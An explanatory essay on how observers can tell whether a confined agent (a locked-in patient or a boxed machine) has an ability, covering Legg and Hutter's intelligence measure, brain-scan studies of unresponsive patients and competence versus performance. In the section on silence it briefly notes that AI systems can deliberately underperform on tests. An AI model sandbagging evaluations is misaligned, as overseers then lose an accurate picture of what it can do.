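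Legg and Hutter's measure can't distinguish between agents in the extreme cases. If only one action is possible, all agents behave identically and get the same score. If an agent has no input, it always receives the same signal, and therefore the same reward. That reward must be zero, because any larger constant reward would eventually add up to more than 1, the measure's limit on total reward. Every agent therefore scores 0. Legg and Hutter don't discuss these cases, but both results follow from their definitions. The results depend only on the interface, so they hold however capable the agent is.

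Legg and Hutter consider an agent that has no goal, or no wish to act on its surroundings. They allow that it might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That isn't true of an agent that has goals but no way to act on them, such as a paralysed patient, to whom it matters a great deal whether the people at the bedside think she understands them.

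### Testing in only a few environments

An observer who can only play chess with the agent learns one term of the sum. In the toy case, if the agent wins every game, its score could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.188. If she can instead try both button games but not chess, she knows its score to within 0.001. Under this measure, she can learn more from a couple of very easy tasks than from one very hard one.

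The same reasoning applies to the full measure. The weights of all environments add up to at most 1, so the untested ones can't contribute more than the remaining weight. The observer can't calculate this remainder exactly, but any program she finds for an environment puts an upper limit on that environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and so a lower limit on its weight.

She could also draw environments at random in proportion to their weights. The average reward over a hundred independent draws would usually be within 0.1 of the true value. But in the toy case, chess would come up only about once in 193 draws, so a hundred draws would probably not include it. The sample would give a good estimate of the overall score but almost no information about performance on rare, complex tasks.

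Legg and Hutter's other suggestion is to work through the environments from the shortest program upwards. The tester would then have to reset the agent each time so that it couldn't learn the order. This is easy if the agent is a program and the tester can restore an earlier copy, but impossible if the agent is a patient.

They don't think these difficulties count against the definition. Similarly, no one can check a sequence of digits for every possible pattern, but statisticians still define randomness as the absence of any pattern and test for as many as they can. If they defined it as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. The comparison also counts against Boring's definition, which defines intelligence by the tests.

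But a lookup table can score highly on this measure. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a version in which later rewards count for less, and point out that an agent could get as close as anyone likes to the top score by storing what AIXI would do for enough of the first steps. Like Block's, the table would usually be too large to build. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would be intelligent. They say they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it succeeds across a huge range of problems.

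That is a consistent view of intelligence. But how the agent produced its successes still matters to an observer who has seen only a few of them, because a smaller table might cover just the cases she tried. Alexander's Lemma 2 shows that in a single deterministic environment, even a recording could produce the same successes.

### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the programming language, or "reference machine". Switching languages changes the Kolmogorov complexity of every object by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in the new language can begin with a translator for the old one. This difference often doesn't matter when the objects are long. But in Legg and Hutter's formula, a ten-bit change in an environment's complexity changes its weight by a factor of about a thousand.

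In the toy case, suppose a new language makes chess very easy to describe and the good button hard to describe, so that they swap weights. The chess program now scores 0.157 and the learner 0.057, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter show that the effect has almost no limit. For example, an agent that never acts gets full reward in an environment that rewards inaction and permanently stops all reward after the first action. Some programming language makes this environment so short to describe that it gets 99 per cent of the weight, so the agent scores at least 0.99 out of a possible 1. The same construction works for any policy that a computer can follow, including that of a machine that prints theorems whatever happens.

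The choice of language can also make AIXI score almost nothing. Someone can look up AIXI's first action and choose a language that puts nearly all the weight on an environment that punishes that action. Or they can build AIXI itself around a bad language, so that it starts with near certainty that departing from some foolish routine will lose it all future reward. As long as the routine yields a little reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never gets evidence that this belief is false. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

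Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these languages are unnatural. A natural language might behave better, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to rank languages by how briefly each can imitate the others, but showed that this method gives no stable answer. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard language still leaves the problem of choosing the standard.

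Requiring short translations to and from the standard language may not exclude the bad languages. By Leike and Hutter's figures, one of their bad languages could imitate the standard language with as few as seven extra bits. The translation in the other direction gets longer as the favoured policy gets more complex, so it may also be short for a language that favours doing nothing, which is about as simple as a policy can be.

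Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple languages to make little difference for highly intelligent machines, since these would do well in most environments. But they had acknowledged in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) that the choice could matter for agents less complex than the reference machine. So their argument is weakest for the simple, narrow systems that an observer most needs to tell apart from boxed agents.

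A third reply is to welcome the dependence. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that it may reflect the existence of many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for example, one could choose a language in which chess-like environments are easiest to program. This seems the most useful reply for confined systems because it lets a tester state openly which domain the score covers, although the score then no longer measures intelligence in general.

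### Skilled agents that score zero

Alexander and Hutter also extend the measure to include punishments, so that rewards range from −1 to 1. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Every environment has a mirror image, which works in the same way except that each reward becomes an equal punishment and each punishment an equal reward.
2. Every agent has a mirror image too, which behaves as the agent would if it confused rewards with punishments.
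3. If an agent earns 0.6 in some environment, its mirror image earns −0.6 in the mirror environment.
4. Some languages give every environment the same weight as its mirror image. In such a language, an agent and its mirror image have opposite overall scores.
5. An agent that ignores rewards is its own mirror image. Its score must equal minus itself, so it is 0.

Such languages exist. It is enough to start each program with a keyword that says whether positive numbers are rewards or punishments.

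The result covers every agent that ignores rewards, however skilful it is. A chess program that uses only the board position earns 1 for winning the ordinary game and −1 for winning the mirror game. It wins both equally often, so it scores 0 overall. A program that makes random legal moves also scores 0, although it would lose to the first program almost every time. A machine that would print theorems regardless of reward scores 0 too.

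Alexander and Hutter think this result is correct. An agent that blindly repeats one action will sometimes be lucky, and the mirror environments cancel out the luck. This argument is convincing for blind repetition, but less so for the chess program, whose wins are not luck. The program's goal is built in, and it can't take a new one from the reward signal. Its score of zero shows that it doesn't respond to rewards, but doesn't measure how well it pursues the goal it has. By contrast, a boxed agent that would respond to rewards can keep a high score even if no reward ever reaches it.

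Scores can now be negative. Alexander and Hutter compare an agent that reliably earns punishments to someone who answers every question in a true-or-false test wrongly, which is as hard as getting them all right. They suggest that ignoring the minus sign is an equally valid way to measure intelligence. This is sensible advice for the observer with the lamp, because guessing would hardly ever get twenty out of twenty wrong. If the machine does so, she should suspect that it has confused red and green.

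### The code between agent and world

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) objects to claims that a program is intelligent in itself. Software does nothing until something interprets it, and the outcome depends on the program, the interpreter and the world together, so such claims leave out the interpreter and the world. Bennett compares this mistake to Descartes' theory that an immaterial mind controls the body through a gland in the brain.

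Legg and Hutter have a partial answer. Their agent is whatever receives the observations and sends the actions, so it already includes the computer that runs the program. Bennett also uses "interpreter" for both the hardware that runs an agent and the reference machine, which Leike and Hutter's results are about. These are different things, since the reference machine only sets how the tester or AIXI weights environments. Bennett admits that his notation is loose here.

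His point is stronger for a boxed agent, which has a real interpreter between it and the observer. The lamp's colours mean nothing without a code. If an assistant swaps the labels, the machine's record drops from perfect to very poor, even though the machine hasn't changed.

Bennett's alternative describes an agent as part of its surroundings. He begins with an "abstraction layer", a finite set of things that can be true or false in the part of the world where the agent operates. A task is a set of inputs and the outputs that are correct for them. When learning from examples, an agent should choose the rule that fits them and excludes the least else, which he calls the weakest rule. He argues that this choice gives the agent the best chance of handling new tasks, and so sets an upper limit on intelligence within a given layer.

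He calls the layer a bottleneck on intelligence and says that some tasks leave little room for more of it. Making a driver cleverer probably won't improve her driving. The same could be true of answering questions limited to what a lamp can convey. But his method treats all the tasks in a layer as equally likely, and those tasks depend on the vocabulary, or stock of facts, that the tester picks. Because he still has to choose a vocabulary, even though he avoids choosing a programming language, it isn't clear that his measure is more objective for comparing agents confined to different inputs and outputs.

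### What an agent must know to succeed

Another approach is to work out what an agent must know to achieve what it does. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent succeeds at enough multi-step goals, its policy alone reveals a world model, which is the probability that each action, taken in each state of the environment, leads to each next state.

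The method uses either-or goals. Roughly, suppose an observer wants to know how often a stiff door opens when a robot pushes it. She tells the robot that it can succeed by pushing the door 100 times and having it open either at most 50 times or more than 50 times. The robot's first move commits it to one of these outcomes. If it picks "more than 50", she raises the number. If it switches to "at most" when the number reaches about 70, the door probably opens about 70 per cent of the time.

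She never has to see the door or look inside the robot. Each answer is a single choice, so it could pass through a one-bit output, but the input has to be wide enough to carry the goals.

The theorem puts a limit on the error. If the true probability is P, the estimate is off by at most

*√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )*.

Here *n* is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ (delta) is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For a probability of 0.5 and an agent that succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.075 with goals of 101 steps and at most 0.0075 with goals of 10,001 steps. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best must have a fairly accurate model if its goals are long enough.

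The proof requires several conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the whole state of the environment and has at least two actions.
- The agent accepts goals as input and always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- The limit on its failure rate holds for every goal of up to *n* steps, though the proof itself needs only *n* well-chosen ones.

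*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of their method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals however much they trained it, which violates the last condition. They still recovered a model with a low average error, and the model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals. Good average performance may therefore be enough in practice, at least in simple environments.

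The theorem gives no such guarantee for an agent that pursues only immediate goals, and a second theorem shows that none is possible. Suppose the robot only has to open the door with its next action, and can push or pull. Its choice can show which action is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work. If both work equally well, pushing is an optimal choice whether the door opens 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. Longer goals avoid this problem because the robot has to choose between totals, which depend on the actual probability.

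A record of one-off answers, such as twenty flashes of the lamp, is closer to the second case. The machine has to get each answer right immediately, and nothing it does changes what happens later. Those answers may show that it knows particular facts, but this theorem doesn't let us infer from them that it can predict what its actions would do.

Even when the theorem applies, the model covers only the environment in which the agent succeeded. A prover that reliably reaches many kinds of goal in Lean must contain information about what each move in Lean does, but it may contain no information about doors. "Contain" here means only that someone could extract the information from the policy, so an enormous lookup table with the right entries would also satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses the information to plan, or what the agent knows in any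 deeper sense.

### Fitting a test to the subject

In 2014, José Hernández-Orallo, David Dowe and a colleague set out universal psychometrics, an attempt to build usable tests for any kind of agent and to measure people, animals and machines within one framework. Ordinary psychological tests assume the subject can understand the instructions and is willing to cooperate. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests also assume the subject isn't just a bundle of programs written to answer IQ questions.

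Animal researchers have long faced these problems. Legg and Hutter cite evidence that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through other senses, so a visual test would underestimate their ability. Researchers can use rewards instead of instructions, but then a rat may fail either because it can't solve the task or because it never worked out what the task was.

Legg and Hutter's formula can't serve as a practical test as it stands, because a computer can only approach its value in the limit (Legg and Veness, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*). Hernández-Orallo's C-Test avoids part of this difficulty by including running time in its measure of complexity, which makes the measure computable. The subject has to continue sequences of letters, each rated for complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and is rated 9. The sequence a,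 a, z, c, y, e, x alternates between two patterns, so it continues with g, and it is rated 12. People have taken the test, with reasonable results. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the subject only predicts and never acts on anything.

The C-Test suits some narrow channels. A patient who can hear could listen to a sequence and indicate the missing letter with five eye movements. But she would have to remember the sequence while she signalled, and she might get tired. A wrong answer could mean she missed the pattern, forgot a letter or moved her eyes at the wrong moment.

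A test of agents that act has to fit the interface even more closely. In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, gave a test based on simple reward environments to people and to Q-learning, a standard learning program. They had to design a display for the people, who can't take in raw symbols as the program does. The people and the program scored similarly, although the people could do many things that the program couldn't. Legg and Hutter had already suspected that people might not score especially high on universal intelligence, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

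To allow for the interface, a researcher could ask healthy volunteers to take the C-Test using only the patient's eye code, at the same speed and with the same breaks. If the patient does as well as the volunteers, she has matched people whose intelligence nobody doubts, using the same code. If the patient and the volunteers all do badly, the code or the test is at fault. The comparison still favours the volunteers, because they don't have her fatigue or illness.

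## What follows when a confined system is silent or fails?

A doctor asks a patient with a brain injury to look up, and nothing happens. The observer outside the sealed room may have the same experience if she asks her question and the lamp stays dark. There are at least five possible explanations:

- The system lacks the ability. The patient can no longer understand speech, or the machine has no way of working out the answer.
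- The channel isn't working. The patient can't move her eyes, or someone has cut the wire to the lamp.
- The system has no motive to respond. Some patients with damage near the front of the brain can move and speak but hardly ever do, a condition that doctors call akinetic mutism. A machine may have nothing to gain by answering.
- The system has misunderstood the task. The patient may think the doctor is talking to somebody else.
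- The system is refusing. A patient may keep still out of anger, and one of Alexander's agents utters "1 = 0" out of spite. AI systems can also underperform on tests deliberately.

Silence is evidence against ability only to the extent that a capable system would have responded. If a capable system responds with probability *s* and an incapable one never does, one failure to respond multiplies the odds that the system is capable by 1 − *s*. This cuts the odds to a hundredth of their previous value when *s* is 0.99, but only to nine tenths when *s* is 0.1. Observers usually have to guess *s*, but researchers have come close to measuring it for some patients.

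### Patients who respond in a scanner

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after a severe head injury. Patients in this state are awake at times but show no sign of awareness. The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her apartment. According to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, blood flow increased in different regions for the two tasks, much as it did in healthy volunteers.

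Four years later, Martin Monti, Owen and others reported similar tests on 54 patients, of whom five could change their brain activity on request. They asked one of the five to answer yes-or-no questions about his life by imagining tennis for one answer and moving around a familiar place for the other. He answered five of six questions correctly and produced no clear pattern for the sixth. Guessing would get all five right one time in 32, so the answers alone are modest evidence. The patterns are further evidence, because random brain activity would rarely have produced either one.

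*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results for 353 adults at six centres. Examiners tested each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. Within a week of that test, researchers gave commands such as "imagine playing tennis" or "open and close your hand" while recording the patient's brain activity. They used fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which picks up electrical activity through the scalp) or both.

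Of the 241 patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) responded to commands on at least one of the brain tests. Of the 112 who visibly followed commands or spoke intelligibly, only 43 (38 per cent) did. The other 69 did not respond on the brain tests, although most or all of them could follow commands.

| Brain test used | Passed, among patients with no visible response | Passed, among patients with a visible response |
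| --- | --- | --- |
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |

The test misses people partly because it is harder than the bedside one. A patient has to remember the instruction and keep concentrating for minutes, whereas at the bedside she may only have to move once. Researchers also set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false alarms, and these patients' awareness comes and goes. Even healthy volunteers sometimes fail, with pass rates ranging from 70 to 100 per cent across studies.

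If a patient who can follow a bedside command has roughly a 38 per cent chance of passing, a failure multiplies the odds that a patient has this ability by only about 0.62. A pass is much stronger evidence. If 5 per cent of patients without the ability passed by accident, for example, a pass would multiply the odds by nearly 8.

On the same figures, many unresponsive patients who failed may understand more than they can show. If unresponsive patients who understood commands passed at the same low rate as visibly responsive patients, and nobody passed by accident, about 65 per cent of the unresponsive group would be able to follow a bedside command if they could move. With an accidental pass rate of 10 per cent, the figure would be about 52 per cent. Bodien and colleagues don't make this calculation, and the assumption of equal pass rates could be wrong in either direction. Unresponsive patients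 may find the scanner task easier than responsive patients with wider damage if their only problem is movement, or harder if their own damage is worse overall.

The 25 per cent figure is uncertain because the centres didn't recruit a representative sample, their individual rates ran from 2 to 45 per cent, and the analysis used each patient's best result, which makes a pass by chance more likely. *Can she hear me?* applies the one-in-four figure to patients with a vegetative diagnosis, but that figure also covers patients who showed some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Among patients in a coma or vegetative state, the rate was 28 out of 140, or 20 per cent.

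Agreement between fMRI and EEG was also barely better than chance, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.04. The tests' failure to detect some able patients can't easily explain a value that low. If half the patients had the ability, and each test independently detected 40 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, kappa would still be about 0.2. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may have changed between tests, or that the two methods measure different things. But they also cite earlier studies in which patients who passed such tests recovered faster and did better a year after the injury, which would be surprising if most passes were due to chance.

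### A speller for a man who could not use his eyes

People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually lose control of their muscles, and some eventually lose the eye movements that others use to communicate. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024) note in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* that complete paralysis of the eyes prevents doctors from even detecting consciousness. It was unclear whether any patient at that stage could still communicate through brain signals. Earlier interfaces had failed, and some researchers had proposed that such patients stop forming intentions after a long time without normal sensation or movement.

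*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a man with ALS who had two arrays of 64 electrodes implanted in the parts of his brain that control movement. During the first 85 days, the researchers asked him questions with known answers and told him to reply with the eye movements he had once used, but they found no usable signal. They also asked him to try or imagine moving his hand, tongue or foot, which produced no consistent response. The electrodes were working, since the cells' activity changed when somebody else moved his fingers.

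On day 86 the team switched to a method in which a computer turned the firing rate of some of his brain cells into a tone. The pitch rose and fell with the rate, and the team asked him to match a target tone. He changed the pitch at the first attempt, first matched a target on day 98, and could spell freely from day 106. To spell, he listened to a synthetic voice offer groups of letters and then single letters, and he raised the tone for yes or lowered it for no. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* reports that he had to make each selection twice to confirm it.

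He averaged 1.08 characters a minute, so a 3,000-character page would take him about 46 hours, compared with 21 using the eye code. But his messages showed far more than an ability to follow commands. He asked for goulash soup, a beer and an album by the band Tool, told his carers how to position his head, and invited his small son to watch a film with him. He also suggested improvements to the speller, sometimes in English because two of the researchers weren't native German speakers.

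The evidence that he wrote these messages is much stronger than the evidence for facilitated communication, because software turned the signals into letters and no helper guided a hand. The researchers chose which cells to use, but they based that choice on the tone-matching exercises before he began to spell, so it couldn't have produced a specific request such as the one for soup. Three people independently judged whether each text was intelligible. Many texts contain misspellings, and a generous reader can find meaning in random letters, but random letters would hardly form whole sentences about his care.

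The man using the speller produced intelligible text on only 44 of 135 days of sessions. On another 63 he used the speller without producing any, and on 28 he did too badly at matching tones to start using it. Someone who tested him on one randomly chosen day would have had about a two-in-three chance of wrongly concluding that he couldn't communicate. If the days were independent, ten failures in a row would happen only about once in 50 times, so they would be fairly strong evidence that he couldn't use the speller.

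The failures before day 86 were not independent in this way, because the team was using methods that didn't work for him. Another year of the same methods might have failed for the same reason. Repeating a test helps when the obstacle comes and goes, like tiredness. If the obstacle is always there, a thousand failures provide little more evidence than one, and the observer needs a different method.

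### Another channel, or a look inside?

The woman in Owen's scanner seemed to show awareness without any behaviour. Whether the scan lets researchers go beyond behavioural tests depends on how they use it.

Owen's team gave the patient an instruction and detected her response through blood flow, just as a doctor might ask a patient to lift a finger and watch for the movement. So the scan worked mainly as another output channel, and it has the usual limits of behavioural tests. It rules out weak muscles as an explanation for silence, but a patient who can't hear or no longer understands speech will fail in the scanner as well as at the bedside, even if she can still reason about shapes.

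A scan can also give clues about the mechanism. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes patients who follow commands from patients whose brains process speech but who show no evidence of conscious processing. Patients in the second group aren't using a signal to answer, so researchers are observing how the brain handles what it receives. This is closer to opening a machine to check for a stored list of replies than to asking it questions.

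The two uses overlap, because researchers could read the tennis signal only after scanning healthy people to learn what brain activity imagining tennis produces. That link came from the brain's anatomy rather than from an agreed code, which Monti's team added afterwards. In the spelling study, a fast or slow firing rate had no natural connection to yes or no, so that signal worked almost exactly like the observer's lamp.

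The yes-or-no questions are good evidence against the objection that hearing the word "tennis" could set off the brain activity automatically, just as a loud noise makes people jump. "Do you have any brothers?" mentions neither tennis nor a house, so the patient has to understand the question, know the answer and remember which picture stands for it. A simple reflex is also less likely because the patient has to sustain the response.

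A response to a command still isn't enough to show intelligence. A voice-controlled lamp switches on when its owner says "on", and nobody thinks it understands her. Doctors infer more from the patient's response because they know she is a person who had a full range of human abilities before the injury and has had no special training for the test. In people, the ability to follow an unfamiliar spoken instruction normally comes with many others. Coelho Mollo appeals to similar knowledge about a system's type in a footnote on locked-in syndrome.

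Brain damage can separate mental abilities that usually go together. A patient may understand the instruction "imagine playing tennis" but be unable to remember a conversation or plan a meal. If she passes a test that uses this instruction, that is good evidence that she can understand some language, pay attention and keep an instruction in mind, but it doesn't show how much else she can do. Observers who know nothing about a sealed machine's design can't infer even those abilities from a pass, because they don't know which abilities go together in such machines.

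### Knowledge that doesn't show

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, approaches these problems with a distinction from linguistics that he credits to Noam Chomsky. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when it uses that knowledge. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim", and a listener who gets lost in a long sentence may know all the grammar but run out of memory. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

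Competence resembles a masked disposition, except that the obstacle is often inside the system, which makes it harder to distinguish from the ability itself. A linguist describing English grammar treats a speaker's poor memory as an obstacle. But IQ tests are designed to measure memory, among other things, so a tester who did the same would exclude part of what she was testing. She has to specify which ability she means before she can excuse a failure.

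The distinction has changed what psychologists believe about infants. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. They can control where they look, and in experiments they stare longer at objects that seem to float in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. Psychologists take this as a sign of surprise, and so as evidence that infants expect unsupported things to fall.

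Working around an obstacle can also strengthen the evidence that a system lacks an ability. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, but they have the wrong vocal tract for it, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience, and he never acquired the rules for building complex sentences. His vocal tract can't explain this failure, and Firestone thinks the result makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. However, one chimpanzee can't settle the matter for the species.

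Firestone recommends the same care when researchers compare people with image-recognition programs. Some programs confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". People would never call it that, but the programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels, which doesn't include "looks a bit like a crossword". When Firestone and a colleague had people choose from the same list, they chose the program's label more often than chance would predict. So some of the difference between people and the program came from the answers available. Giving people the program's labels is the reverse of letting the patient's volunteers use her eye code, but it has the same purpose.

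Researchers can also give the machine a human limitation. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a program call a cat a dog. One team looked for changes that would fool programs that received their pictures through a model of the human retina. Those changes also made the cat look like a dog to people, at least when they saw it only briefly. Part of the original difference between people and programs apparently came from the eye rather than from what the brain does with the picture.

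Another of Firestone's examples is less convincing. Many programs classified pictures by texture and called a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant. After training on pictures in which texture didn't help, they used shape. Firestone concludes that they could have used shape all along. But the training changed the programs internally, so it shows only that programs of that design can learn to use shape, not that the original trained programs already could.

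He also describes a failure that he thinks reflects a real lack of ability. In one study, researchers trained nine image-recognition networks of a common type to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine performed at or near chance. People learned one of the problems from six examples, but the best network was still at chance after a million. The task had only two possible answers, and the networks could detect the shapes and solve other problems with similar pictures. According to the researchers, such networks would need fundamental changes to how they work to succeed efficiently. In the earlier terms, those changes would add a skill rather than a limb. The study tested only those networks, trained in that way, so it doesn't show what other image-recognition systems can do.

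In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) also call for rigorous comparisons between people and algorithms on the same task. Firestone's examples show that it can be hard to define "the same task". Experimenters reward rodents with water or cocaine, children with stickers and adults with money, because giving all of them dollars would make the tasks less similar. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Cameron Buckner warns of a related bias, in which people score machines and animals against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

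The opposite danger is excusing every failure by naming a new obstacle. Such an explanation is useful only if it predicts something. If a patient fails because her eyes are too weak to signal with, she should do better with another output. If several well-chosen changes make no difference, the ability is much less likely to be there.

### What a system would do if it tried

Removing obstacles to performance doesn't deal with a system that could respond but isn't trying to. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability, roughly, when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They develop this account for large language models, and the quotation marks are there because they don't assume that a model is an agent with intentions.

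On this account, a failure doesn't count as inability if the system wasn't trying, so an unwilling machine can still count as intelligent, as it can on Block's account of capacities. "Reliably" excludes lucky guesses, but the tester also has to choose tasks that test the ability in question. Harding and Sharadin give the example of testing whether Kevin can tell real Ming vases from forgeries. Testing him on vases from the earlier Yuan dynasty is useful only if the two kinds are similar enough. If they aren't, he could fail the test and still know a lot about Ming vases.

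The tester must also decide which parts belong to the model. Companies often add other software to a language model, such as a filter that blocks certain questions or replies. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the central mathematical function that scores every possible next piece of text, and treat everything else as part of the testing conditions. If a filter deletes a correct answer, the model still produced it, like the machine whose printer cable someone has cut. But if the model's training has made it decline to answer, the refusal is part of the function itself, and it differs from an inability only in that the model did not try to answer.

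A failure shows inability only if the system tried, so the observer needs some sign of effort that doesn't depend on success. If she counts only successful attempts as trying, no failure can show inability, but if she counts every response to a clear instruction as trying, she will mistake a refusal for inability.

Brain recordings sometimes provide evidence when behaviour does not. If a paralysed patient hears "open and close your hand" and produces the brain activity of someone attempting it, researchers have evidence that she tried, even though her hand stays still. That evidence depends on comparisons with people who can move, and nobody has an equivalent reference group for a machine of unknown design.

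A system may also be unable to try. In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man with such a horror of red sweets that he can't choose to take one. He would succeed if he tried, but it seems wrong to say that he can take one. A patient with akinetic mutism raises the same problem if her injury has damaged whatever starts an action. On Harding and Sharadin's rough formula, she may still have the capability to answer. That seems right if we are asking whether she can reason, but wrong if we are asking whether she can hold a conversation. Observers can apply the formula sensibly only after they specify which ability they are asking about.

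### Goals and skill

Watching the system in more situations doesn't always help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues it. They describe an agent in two parts:

- The reward function, R, gives a score to each action in each situation. It represents what the agent wants.
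- The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes.

The observer knows only the policy, π = p(R), and has to work out the planner p and the reward function R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it receives, so any reward function fits.

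Suppose someone asks the machine with the lamp whether 7 is prime, and it correctly flashes green for yes. They then ask whether 91 is prime, and it flashes green again, which is wrong because 91 is 7 times 13.

| What the machine may want | What its skill must then be like |
| --- | --- |
| To give right answers | It is right about 7 but makes a mistake about 91 |
| To give wrong answers | It makes a mistake about 7 but knows that 91 isn't prime |
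| To flash green | It gets exactly what it wants |
| To be right about 7 and wrong about 91 | It gets exactly what it wants |
| Nothing in particular | It flashes green whatever it wants |

The same ambiguity affects a lamp that never lights. The machine may want to answer and be completely unable to, or it may want to keep the lamp dark and do so perfectly. Opening the door wouldn't settle which, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. A wider channel can help distinguish a boxed agent from a narrow system, but it doesn't by itself show what either wants.

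Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, makes the problem worse. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair of planner and reward function can have a program much shorter than the shortest one for the policy. The explanations "it wants to do exactly what it does" and "it wants nothing and does this anyway" each add only a few instructions to the policy's program, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds very little to the program's length, so the explanation that an agent skilfully seeks a goal is about as simple as the explanation that it seeks the opposite and gets everything backwards.

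An explanation people would accept seems to need more information, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. They point out that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that even one person's view changes from one occasion to another, so the policy alone doesn't seem to determine the right division. All these comparisons, like Legg and Hutter's measure, also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language.

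People still judge each other's aims and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that observation alone can't supply, about which goals are likely and what roughly sensible behaviour looks like. Such assumptions quickly narrow the possibilities in the table. If we assume the machine has the same aim for every question, we can rule out the fourth row. If we assume mistakes are more common on hard questions than easy ones, the second row becomes unlikely, since a machine that gets 91 right would probably not get 7 wrong.

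The observer can then ask whether 8 is prime. A red flash would rule out the third and fifth rows and leave the explanation that the machine aims to give right answers but is weak at factoring. The question helps only because she has already excluded goals contrived to fit its answers, such as being right about 7 and 8 and wrong about 91.

Looking inside the system may also help, because opposite aims can lead to the same behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if he has the last two tens. Instead of folding, she calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want the money and think from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think from his confident manner that he has the tens.

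If Alice were a program, an observer could read the code and see whether it calls when it estimates a high chance of winning or a low one. That works only if the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, and the label could be wrong. Brains have no labels, so with a human Alice it would be easier to watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, though interpreting that also relies on assumptions about what people want.

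### When failure is strong evidence

The best evidence that a system lacks an ability is that it fails one kind of question while succeeding at another through the same channel. Suppose a patient has learned the eye code, and her doctor mixes 20 easy questions about her family with 20 yes-or-no questions about sums, all about the same length. She gets every family question right but only 10 of the sums. Her answers about her family show that she can hear, knows the code, is awake and is willing to answer at least some questions. A score of exactly 10 on the sums is about 27,000 times more probable if she is guessing than if she can do them and has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right.

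She could still be guessing on purpose, or she may not know the words the doctor uses for arithmetic. He can explain the words and start with very easy sums. If she gets those right and does steadily worse as they get harder, the natural explanation is that her ability is limited. Someone faking could produce the same pattern, but would have to judge how hard each sum was.

A score well below half, such as 4 out of 20, would instead suggest that the patient knows the answers, as it would for the machine with the lamp. If she hasn't mixed up her signals, she is probably avoiding the right answers. Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect people who pretend to have lost their memory.

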